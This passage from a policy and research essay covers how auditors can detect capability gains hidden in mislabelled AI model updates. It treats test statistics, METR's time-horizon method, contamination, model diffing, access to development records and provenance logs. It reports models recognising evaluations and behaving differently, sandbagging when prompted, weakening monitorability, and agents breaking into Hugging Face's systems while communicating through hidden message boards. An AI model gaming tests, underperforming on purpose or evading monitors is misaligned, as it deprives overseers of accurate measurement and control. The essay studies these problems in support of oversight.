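Providers rarely keep old versions available for long. Facchini audited four models in September 2025. A year later, the providers had retired two of them, and a hosting company had withdrawn a third from the service he used. OpenAI still served the fourth but announced in October 2026 that it would shut the model down in January 2027. Providers' stated notice periods ranged from none to six months. Mistral and OpenAI each gave three months' notice for a model that should have had six under their general policies, although OpenAI's policy allows less for safety or compliance reasons. None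 of the contracts he read guaranteed that a model would stay the same. Anthropic promises to preserve its models' weights for as long as the company exists, which would help testers if it also let them run the old models.

Facchini calls the period during which an audit result stays accurate its "temporal validity". This period can end in two ways. In version drift, the provider changes how it serves the same model, for example by adding a safety filter. In product drift, the provider removes or replaces the model behind a name. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google recorded the change in its changelog, but an auditor who looked only at the model's responses would have seen no notice of it.

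The bias that the audit measured persisted in newer models, but its form changed. In all sixteen runs, across five providers, models gave more money to founders from elite universities. When DeepSeek's older model chose to invest, it gave elite founders about €30,000 more than others. Its successor gave them only about €9,000 more, but their advantage in funding rates grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who rechecked only the amounts invested would have thought that the preference had shrunk. A capability could shift in the same way, from short answers to long projects, so a retest should use more than one kind of task.

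Successor models tend to be stronger, so an outdated test result is more likely to understate than overstate what the deployed system can do.

Facchini recommends repeating audits when a model changes, rather than at fixed intervals, and including a version record in every response. This suits announced updates, but an auditor who waits for an announcement will miss a silent one, so regular checks are still necessary.

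### The smallest gain a test can detect

Suppose the old version solves 60% of 500 tasks and the new version scores a little higher. The tester can use a standard method to check whether the difference is real.

Each task is a pass or a fail. With a success probability p of 0.6, the variance of one result is

p(1 − p) = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

The variance of the average over 500 tasks is 0.24/500 = 0.00048. If the tester treats the two versions' results as independent, the variances add up to 0.00096. The standard error of the difference is the square root of this sum, about 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.

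At the usual 5% significance level, the tester counts a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 6.1 points. But an update with a true gain of exactly 6.1 points would pass that threshold only half the time, because chance pushes the observed gain down as often as up. To detect the gain 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

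(1.96 + 0.84) × 3.1 ≈ 8.7 points.

A tester can do much better by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing them task by task. Tasks that both versions solve, or that both fail, then drop out of the calculation. Suppose the outcome changes on 10% of the tasks. The difference on each task is +1, −1 or 0, and for a small net gain its variance is about 0.10. The standard error becomes

√(0.10/500) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 points,

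and the reliably detectable gain falls to 2.8 × 1.4 ≈ 4 points. In that case the new version might solve 35 tasks that the old one failed and fail 15 that the old one solved, a net gain of 20 tasks out of 500.

| | Independent runs | Paired by task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the difference | 3.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Observed gain that counts as significant | 6.1 points | 2.8 points |
| True gain detected 80% of the time | 8.7 points | 4.0 points |
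| Chance of detecting a true 3-point gain | 16% | 56% |

Detecting smaller gains takes many more tasks. With the same 10% of outcomes changing, a paired test needs about 870 tasks to detect a gain of 3 points reliably and about 7,800 to detect 1 point. Repeated attempts also help, and if the changed outcomes come purely from randomness in the models' answers, four attempts per task by each version halve the smallest detectable gain to 2 points.

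Similar tasks make the test less sensitive. An update that fixes one variant of a problem tends to fix the others too, so ten variants provide less information than ten unrelated tasks. If the 500 tasks came in 50 families of ten, and changes within a family had a correlation of 0.2, the variance would be multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The smallest gain the paired test could detect would then rise from 4 points to about 6.6.

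### Small gains that add up

Suppose a developer ships five updates, each of which adds 3 points. A tester who compares each version with the previous one, using independent runs, has a 16% chance of detecting each update. With fresh runs for every comparison, the chance that all five go undetected is 0.84⁵, or about 42%. Together, the updates raise the score from 60% to 75%, and a direct comparison of the first and last versions would almost certainly reveal that gain.

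Pairing makes it much less likely that all five updates go undetected, because it gives each one a 56% chance of detection. But a statistically significant gain may still be too small to require a report. Under a five-point margin, each 3-point update passes even if the tester measures it perfectly, so the tester still has to compare every update with the same fixed baseline.

A maintenance label needs evidence that any capability gain is smaller than the margin. Finding no significant gain is weak evidence of this, since a small or noisy test will rarely find one. Suppose the observed gain is 1 point and the margin is 5. With independent runs, the 95% confidence interval extends from −5.1 to 7.1 points, so the gain could exceed the margin. With pairing, it extends from −1.8 to 3.8, which supports the label. Requiring this evidence would give developers a reason to pay for larger tests, whereas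 they benefit from small tests if the label only requires that no significant gain was found.

An equivalence test checks whether any change is smaller than a chosen size. Facchini used one on the GPT-4.1 snapshot and could rule out a shift of 0.2 standard deviations or more for five of the nine effects he measured. For the other four, the data were too uncertain to show whether a shift that large had occurred.

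### Scores that move while the model stands still

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which METR expects an agent to succeed half the time. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success.

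Until 3 March 2026, METR's software mistakenly penalised steep curves. This made every curve a little too flat, which raised the estimated horizons of the strongest models. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reported that the correction had cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, although the models had not changed.

A correction like this can hide a real gain. Suppose an archive lists an old version at 10 hours, but the corrected method would give it 8. An update then raises the true figure by 25%, so METR measures the new version at 10 hours. Comparing that result with the archived figure would show no gain. To avoid this, testers need to keep the result of every task and analyse both versions with the same software.

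Even without a mistake, the choice of curve can produce odd results. METR's analyst changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success in Claude Opus 4.6's record. This hypothetical model was strictly better than the real one, yet its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve could now drop more steeply. An update that only removed careless mistakes on easy tasks could therefore look like a loss of capability. Other reasonable curves lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 35%, although most of the alternative estimates stayed within METR's wide confidence intervals.

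A tester who reports only an overall score can miss such changes. Comparing the two versions' results on each task would show that an Opus 4.6 updated to make fewer careless mistakes had improved on short tasks and done no worse on the rest.

### Leaked and saturated tests

A score can also rise because test questions have entered the training data, which researchers call contamination. This is a particular problem for before-and-after tests, because if a question was published after the old version finished training, only the new version can have learned the answer.

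Comparing results on public and private tasks is a partial check for contamination. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. For most models, removing them changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10%. For Opus 4.6, removing them cut the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The model also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so METR suspected that the drop mainly reflected the large effect a few tasks can have on the estimate. A gap between public and private results is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove contamination.

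A developer can also tune a model to a known test without copying any answers, for example by training on similar problems. To keep a maintenance label, the developer could pick the candidate version that gained least on the official hacking test.

Private tasks make this harder, and testers can replace them regularly in case some leak. Each new set will differ in difficulty from the last, so testers also have to run the model's old version on it. Testing a closed model means sending the private tasks through the provider's servers. When METR tests open models, it looks for hosts that keep no record of its requests.

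Private tests can also become saturated, meaning that their tasks are too easy to measure the best models well. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) expanded METR's set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had measured how long people took on only five of those 31, and the rest relied on estimates. Even with the larger set, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the estimate. Soon afterwards, a progress report from METR (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. An update that raised a model's time horizon from 20 hours to 30 might therefore not show up clearly in the results.

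### Models that recognise tests

A before-and-after test assumes that a model tries equally hard before and after the update. This assumption may fail if the model can tell when it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness.

Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each record to a model with up to five questions about whether it came from a test, and counted how often the model answered yes. The resulting AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best. The study did not measure whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.

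Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

There is evidence that awareness of being tested affects models' behaviour. In a September 2025 study with OpenAI, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, added or removed models' written reasoning about being tested. This changed how often the models took covert actions, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). The paper also cites work in which researchers adjusted this awareness inside several models and found that the direction of the effect varied by model.

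Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published on 3 November 2026. The study compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real cases from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated. All six behaved worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although one might expect them to behave better under observation.

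This may be because the models misjudged the purpose of the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases were only approximately matched to real ones, and six models is a small sample.

If those two success rates applied to another test, an update that changed only the model's guesses could shift the score without giving the model any new skill. The model would score about 42% with half its guesses right and about 54% with 80% right. That 12-point rise is larger than the 8.7 points from the worked example.

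A model might also fail on purpose. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* calls underperformance during testing "sandbagging" and warns that it could lead to wrong decisions about safety. The institute found that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted to, according to a summary of its research in CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). This doesn't show that models do it unprompted, but even a modest amount of sandbagging would be enough to hide an upgrade. If an update raises a model's true success rate from 60% to 70%, but the new version deliberately fails one in seven of the tasks it could solve, it will still score 60%.

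Testers often look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it is sandbagging or knows it is being tested. This can miss cases, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. The method may also become less reliable. On 2 December 2026 AISI published results from pre-release tests tracking how easily overseers can catch AI agents misbehaving. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties this depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

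### How far stronger elicitation helps

Better prompts, more attempts and better tools solve the ordinary problem of inadequate testing, where a model fails a task it could do. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers who sign it to use state-of-the-art methods of this kind, known as elicitation, that match the resources of likely attackers.

The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers reported about elicitation for their 2025 models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some methods. Google DeepMind allowed 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests, and OpenAI allowed 12. The institute found no mention of methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. These five may still have elicited their models' capabilities properly, but an outsider couldn't repeat their procedures on a later version.

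These methods work less well on a model that recognises the test. More attempts help if the model fails at random, but not if it deliberately fails every time. More realistic tasks should help, though even in simulations built from real conversations, inconsistent answers from the simulated tools can reveal the test. According to Infobae, OpenAI has found that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. In a before-and-after test, the old version may therefore treat a task as real while the new one recognises it as a test.

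Testers can at least measure how well each version distinguishes the test from real use. They could give each version records of both, as Li and colleagues did, and ask it which are which. If the new version is much better at telling them apart, an unchanged capability score is weaker evidence that capability has not risen.

Fine-tuning is a stronger remedy. The tester trains the model on correct solutions to similar tasks, which pushes it towards solving them regardless of what it believes about the test. But fine-tuning can also teach the skill the tester is trying to measure, so both versions need the same training. Even then, the new version may score higher only because it learns faster. Fine-tuning also requires the provider's permission or access to the weights, which most outsiders lack.

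Elicitation works better for proving a gain than for ruling one out. If the new version solves tasks that the old one couldn't solve with equal elicitation effort, and nobody finds contamination or cheating, the gain is real. If the scores are equal, the versions may be equally capable, or the new one may be performing below its ability.

### Permission to test

Outsiders who run such a test may also break their contract with the provider. Six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined have terms that may restrict it. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking, forbidding use of the service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, have broader clauses against using their services for competing products. A university that publishes a comparison isn't obviously building a competing product, but the prospect of a court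 case may still deter it.

Providers sometimes enforce these clauses. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under one of them, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case doesn't show that Anthropic would treat an academic the same way. A researcher who depends on access to several models may still not want to risk losing it.

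The safe harbour that Abraham and Bucknall propose for good-faith testers has parallels in copyright, financial regulation and whistleblower protection.

Its conditions would need care. If testers had to give notice before a test, the provider could treat their requests differently, so notice should come afterwards. Any requirement to publish methods shouldn't cover private tasks, because publishing them would make them useless for testing the next update. A strict ban on commercial aims might exclude paid auditing firms, which are among the few outsiders able to run hundreds of long tasks on two versions of a model.

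A safe harbour would protect testers from penalties, but it wouldn't oblige a provider to keep the old version running or to switch off filters that hide what the new one can do. A rule on model retirement could deal with the old version, for example by requiring the provider to keep the last fully assessed version available to accredited testers until a newer one had passed a full assessment. Maintaining one extra model for occasional use would be a much smaller burden than serving it to the public.

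## Access to weights and development records

People inside a company can answer many questions that an outside tester cannot. They know which weights they replaced, what they trained the model to do and how the new version scored before release. An auditor with some of the same access can expose more mislabelled updates, but every kind of access has gaps.

| What the auditor can use | A mislabelled update it could expose | One it would miss |
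|---|---|---|
| Outputs | A "bug fix" after which the model solves many more of the auditor's tasks | A gain in a skill that nobody thought to test |
| Log probabilities | New weights under an unchanged version name | A new tool that leaves the model's first token alone |
| Fine-tuning | A gain that refusals or deliberate underperformance had hidden | A gain from software outside the model |
| Full weights | New training behind an update described as a software repair | A better scaffold around the same weights |
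| Development records | A gain that engineers aimed for or measured, and the release notes left out | A gain that nobody intended or measured |

With fine-tuning access, the auditor sends training examples and the provider trains a private copy of the model on them. Development records include training logs, lists of training data, code changes and internal test results.

An auditor who has the weights but no records may not know which tools and instructions the product gives the model. An auditor who has the records but cannot run the model has to trust the developer's scores.

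### Comparing two sets of weights

The simplest comparison uses a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, so matching hashes show, for practical purposes, that two files are identical. If a developer says that an update only repaired a parser, the weights should have the same hash before and after. But a mismatch doesn't show how much the weights changed, because storing the same model at lower precision changes the hash as completely as months of new training would.

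A distance measures how far the weights have moved. If wᵢ is a weight in the old version and w′ᵢ the same weight in the new one, the usual measure, called the L2 distance, is

d = √(Σᵢ (w′ᵢ − wᵢ)²)

Chauvin and colleagues measured L2 distances for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, after ordinary fine-tuning and after low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA). Each training step used one conversation.

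| Training steps | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Full divided by LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000000043 | 0.000013 | about 3,000 |
| 16 | 0.000000095 | 0.00013 | about 1,400 |
| 256 | 0.000014 | 0.0035 | 250 |

After 256 conversations, LoRA had moved the weights about as far as full fine-tuning did after one. An auditor who investigated only distances above 0.001 would have caught the fully fine-tuned version and passed the LoRA version, though both had trained on 256 conversations. Nobody compared the two versions' skills, so we don't know whether they learned equally well. The experiment used the same learning rate (the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights) for both methods. Engineers usually set it higher for LoRA, which would narrow the gap in distance.

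The gap has a geometric cause. The full update to one layer is a sum of independent directions of change, with sizes σ₁, σ₂, … in decreasing order, and its length is √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …). A LoRA update of rank k (8 in this experiment) can at best reproduce the k largest directions, so its length is at most √(σ₁² + … + σₖ²). A LoRA update may therefore be short and still contain much of what the model learned in training.

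A large distance between the old and new weights is weak evidence of a capability gain, because random noise can also produce one. An engineer could also produce one without changing any of the model's answers, by reordering the neurons in a layer and rearranging their connections to match.

Access to both sets of weights is more useful for running the two versions than for subtracting one set from the other. The auditor can switch off the filters, fine-tune both copies in the same way and test a baseline version that the provider no longer sells.

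### Interpreting the differences between versions

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model. In a branch called model diffing, they compare two versions of a model. Many model diffing methods use activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The researcher gives both versions the same text and looks for systematic differences in their activations.

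*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that training a model on a narrow subject leaves traces that let a researcher identify the subject. The paper also reviews older tools, such as crosscoders, which are used to find features (internal patterns that often correspond to a concept) that only one of the two models being compared has.

Another approach, by Aranguri and McGrath, exaggerates the difference between the versions to bring out rare behaviour. If z is the score that a version gives to a token, the researcher can sample from

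z* = z_new + α(z_new − z_old)

where α sets the amount of exaggeration. Suppose the old version behaves in a certain way once in a million answers and the new one once in 10,000. In the simplest case, with two possible tokens and α = 1, the exaggerated model does so about once in 100 answers. A test of 500 answers would probably miss the behaviour in the new version, but the exaggerated model would show it about five times.

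*Diff Mining* (2026) also uses token scores. It runs both versions of a model over a fixed collection of text, records where their scores differ, and condenses the differences into a list of tokens that characterise the update. When researchers fine-tuned a model on two distinct subjects, one way of condensing the differences separated the two subjects. An auditor could use this to check a maintenance label. If the release notes describe a repair to tool calls, a group of tokens about tool calls would be expected, but a second group about breaking into computers would need an explanation.

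Some researchers train models to describe the changes in words. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter, a small add-on to the model, on artificial weight changes whose effects they knew. When they attached it to a compatible fine-tuned model, the model described what its fine-tuning had changed. The descriptions were accurate in two proof-of-concept settings, one with hidden behaviours and one with newly learned knowledge. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examines a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. The tool is trained on the original model, so one difficulty is that it must also interpret activations from fine-tuned versions that were not included in its training.

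An auditor may not always need access to a model's internals. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tests a method that uses only outputs. A language model lists the differences between two versions' answers to each prompt, software groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group as a claim such as "Model A does X more". Another model then checks the claims against pairs of answers. This method performed about as well as one that passed the same answers through a second model and analysed that model's internal features. However, the output-only method can find only differences that the chosen prompts bring out.

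These methods are still far from being able to settle a dispute over a commercial update. *Diff Mining* notes that earlier methods either need too much computation or struggle with more complex fine-tuning. A commercial update may involve complex fine-tuning that mixes training on many subjects. The methods produce a subject or a description, which an auditor can use to choose capability tests but not to predict how much the score will rise.

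### What development records show

Records could settle many labels faster than weights, because they show what the developer was trying to do and what it found. Four are especially useful:

- The request that started the work gives the update's purpose, in words written before anyone drafted the release notes.
- The training log gives the computation used. Repairing a parser needs no training at all.
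- The list of rewarded tasks shows which skills reinforcement learning was meant to improve.
- The internal scores compare the new version with the old one, often on tests that outsiders have never seen.

Release notes might describe an update as a repair to tool calls. If the code history shows a new parser and the weights haven't changed, the auditor only has to check whether the evaluators had used the faulty parser. If the training log shows a week of reinforcement learning on writing exploits, the auditor has good reason to doubt the maintenance label before running any tests. If the model's internal hacking score also rose by more than the agreed margin, the auditor could conclude that the label was wrong. Reading these records might take a day or two if the developer keeps them in order, whereas METR needs at least a week or two to test one model.

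Records can also separate a false label from a mistaken one. They are weakest where the developer never looked, as with sycophancy in GPT-4o.

A company's summary of its records is a poor substitute for the records. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and OpenAI published a report on it in August. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, says outside experts found that staff had noticed in May and June that models were communicating through hidden message boards, and had let the training continue. OpenAI's report did not include this finding.

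Even a detailed report can fail to support its conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed the research and development section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of its model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions.

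Auditors can also be given more material than they can read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An audit of a single update would involve far less material, but a developer could still hide the important page among thousands of others.

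### Staff interviews and whistleblowers

Interviews help an auditor find the relevant page in the development records. An engineer can explain why a task was on the list of tasks rewarded in training, or mention a test whose results were left out of the official file. Interviews work best when the employer does not choose which staff are interviewed.

OpenAI's current programme for outside assessors restricts their conversations with employees. According to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report republished by Head Topics, Apollo Research's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them without the company's advance approval. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors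 can ask to speak to other employees.

Apollo also can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI against careless remarks and rumours. But if the only evidence of an unrecorded test in a dispute over a label was an engineer's memory of it, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation to publish that evidence.

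Whistleblowers can go to the authorities without the company's permission, as a Volkswagen employee did in 2015. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. California's SB 53 protects a narrower group, which may not include the engineer who chose an update's training tasks. Regulators can't rely on someone coming forward whenever an update is mislabelled, so the absence of complaints is weak evidence that the labels are accurate.

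### What regulators and institutes can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers and demand documents and information from them. If this material is not enough to judge whether a provider is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

Huxiu reports that on 29 August Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission, confirmed its first formal requests for information, which went to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Commission did not publish the full list. The requests reportedly focused on systemic risk, after a summer in which several companies' models broke into outside systems during tests. The Commission can impose the same fines for a false, incomplete or misleading answer as for other breaches of the Act.

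The Commission could use these powers to investigate a maintenance label. It could ask which tasks were rewarded in training a named update and how the model scored before and after, and the provider would risk a fine if it left something out. Huxiu points out that the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This gap matters less for updates, because the updated model is already on the market when somebody questions its label.

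Some American states have other ways of obtaining records. Illinois's new law will require annual third-party audits, according to Huxiu. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the Attorney General called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, but usually takes far longer than an update stays in service.

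Government institutes such as UK AISI mostly depend on what developers offer. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to give independent evaluators adequate access, for example to activations, token scores and the model's written reasoning, as well as information such as relevant training data and past test results. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found more limited access. The deepest technical access that any of eight developers described was an API to a version without filters or refusal training, which OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had provided. The longest continuous access that OpenAI gave testers before a launch was two to three weeks, and Google DeepMind gave three to five. The institute found no mention of external testing at Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

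Evaluators gained more access in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared some unpublished information, such as how they used the models internally. METR stated that, apart from the exceptions it named, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But this was a single month-long exercise, and it would not have covered a patch released in April.

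### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Independent evaluators based permanently inside a company could examine patches released between such exercises. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having independent evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic began first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started to receive "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, and the company can ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of the model's architecture.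 UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR considers the removal justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews and need permission to publish.

OpenAI's version, announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, involves METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The company promised assessors some of the resources that its own researchers use, including model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code and training data. These are the records that an auditor of updates would want, but each group sees only part of them:

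- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, sampling its checkpoints and the records of how the model behaved.
- Apollo will have six people there for four months, investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers.
- Goodfire will analyse training runs from the inside, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests for six weeks from early December.

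Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. The published terms support his conclusion, though OpenAI says it expects the access to deepen.

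By early December, Anthropic had given METR access to its systems, and OpenAI had signed agreements for a narrower pilot. Neither programme is designed to check whether updates are labelled accurately. METR's broad remit at Anthropic would probably allow it to investigate a suspicious patch, but an assessor studying one training run or one set of tests at OpenAI might never see such a patch.

### The auditor clause of the White House accord

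Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, the one-page voluntary agreement commits them to "four layers of controls and audits": internal controls, an internal team to check them, audits by an external firm, and reviews by each company's board.

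The companies have been slow to set dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day.

The clause may do little to verify update labels. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes internal controls that monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical threats and stop them from gaining unintended access to other systems. An auditor could confirm that these controls work without checking how the company labels its patches. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited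 AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in stricter requirements, but a company that picks its own auditor has an incentive to pick a lenient one.

### Theft, trade secrets and delay

Developers have serious reasons for limiting access. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards, and every extra copy creates another opportunity for theft. Training records could help a competitor reproduce the model. Anthropic cites security and commercial sensitivity as reasons for not publishing information about computation and training.

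*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, made similar objections while experts were drafting the EU Code. It warned that describing "each step or stage" of training could reveal trade secrets, and that frequent reports would take safety engineers away from their work. It also opposed "non-restrictive" access for evaluators and preferred options such as external research and bug bounties (rewards for people who report faults). Those options are inexpensive and often useful, but they rely mainly on outputs, so they would miss many of the capability gains that records could reveal.

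Supervised access on the developer's premises addresses much of the concern about theft, because the auditor can run a comparison on the company's machines and leave with only the hashes and test scores. METR's arrangement with Anthropic shows that a company can also let outsiders read confidential material while limiting what they publish. A public finding about a maintenance label could be very short, covering only which update the auditor examined, whether capability rose by more than the margin, and whether the developer had withheld anything important.

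An auditor who arrives only after a dispute begins has to negotiate access, which makes delay harder to avoid. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit, but a wrong label can be corrected in an afternoon. Evaluators who already work inside the company could read the records while engineers prepare the update, and the company could release urgent patches before that review.

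On-site access still leaves the developer in charge of what the auditor sees. One remedy is to give the auditor a complete list of updates and let the auditor choose which to examine, including some at random. If a developer falsely labels 5 of its 100 updates in a year and the auditor examines 20 at random, the chance of picking at least one of the five is about 68%. The developer would also have to keep proper records for all 100, since it wouldn't know which the auditor would ask for.

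## Proving which model is being served

An auditor who examines an update on a company's premises can't see whether the public servers run the same version. Confirming that requires a chain of custody, which is a link between the evaluated model and the one serving customers that outsiders can check.

An evaluation proves little about a service without evidence that the service runs the model that was evaluated. If the developer serves new weights under the same name, customers and regulators will probably assume the old result describes the new model.

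### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall looked for a chain of custody at nine developers that offer their own models through an API, and examined seven companies that host models. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions, plus four that apply only to hosts. One rater answered them all using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score.

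| What the developer provides | Developers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers with a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| An evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to match an API response to an evaluation | 0 |
| A usage policy tied to a particular version | 0 |

Most of these developers test their models seriously and publish the results, but don't link those results to the models they serve. A low score means only that Abraham and Bucknall found no public evidence, and a single rater may have misjudged some borderline cases. The two zeros are more certain because the researchers searched documentation, archived pages and appendices for counterexamples before accepting them.

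Anthropic is the partial exception. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, which customers can request by its identifier. But some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards, so not every score describes the released model.

An auditor of OpenAI's GPT-5 would start with the 40-page system card, which gives safety scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. These names refer to product lines whose contents change over time. The API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't identify which snapshot produced the scores, so the auditor can't tell which one to retest. OpenAI's usage policies don't identify it either, because they cover the whole service, and its terms may restrict the benchmarking that could.

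Naming the snapshot would solve only part of the problem. The provider's software inserts the model name into an API response, and it could insert the same name whatever model it was running. One name can also cover different products. Azure, for example, serves GPT-5 models with default content filters that OpenAI's own API does not apply.

### A public log of versions

A stronger scheme could work like this:

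1. The developer hashes each part of the system separately, including the weights, system prompt, filters, tools and serving software. For short secret texts such as system prompts, it adds a long random number before hashing, so that outsiders can't find the text by hashing guesses.
2. Evaluators compute the same hashes for the system they test and include them in their report.
3. The developer publishes the hashes in an append-only log, a public record that it can add to but can't alter unnoticed.
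4. Secure hardware in the provider's servers hashes what it loads and signs the result. This signed statement is an attestation.
5. The customer's software checks the signature and looks up the hashes in the log before it sends a request.
6. Every new set of hashes carries a declared reason for the change.

Under *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for commercial APIs, the developer would commit to a longer list that also covers number formats, the tokenizer, document templates and the rule for choosing each token.

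The log resists tampering because each entry depends on the one before. If eₙ is the new entry and H is the hash function, the log's current fingerprint is

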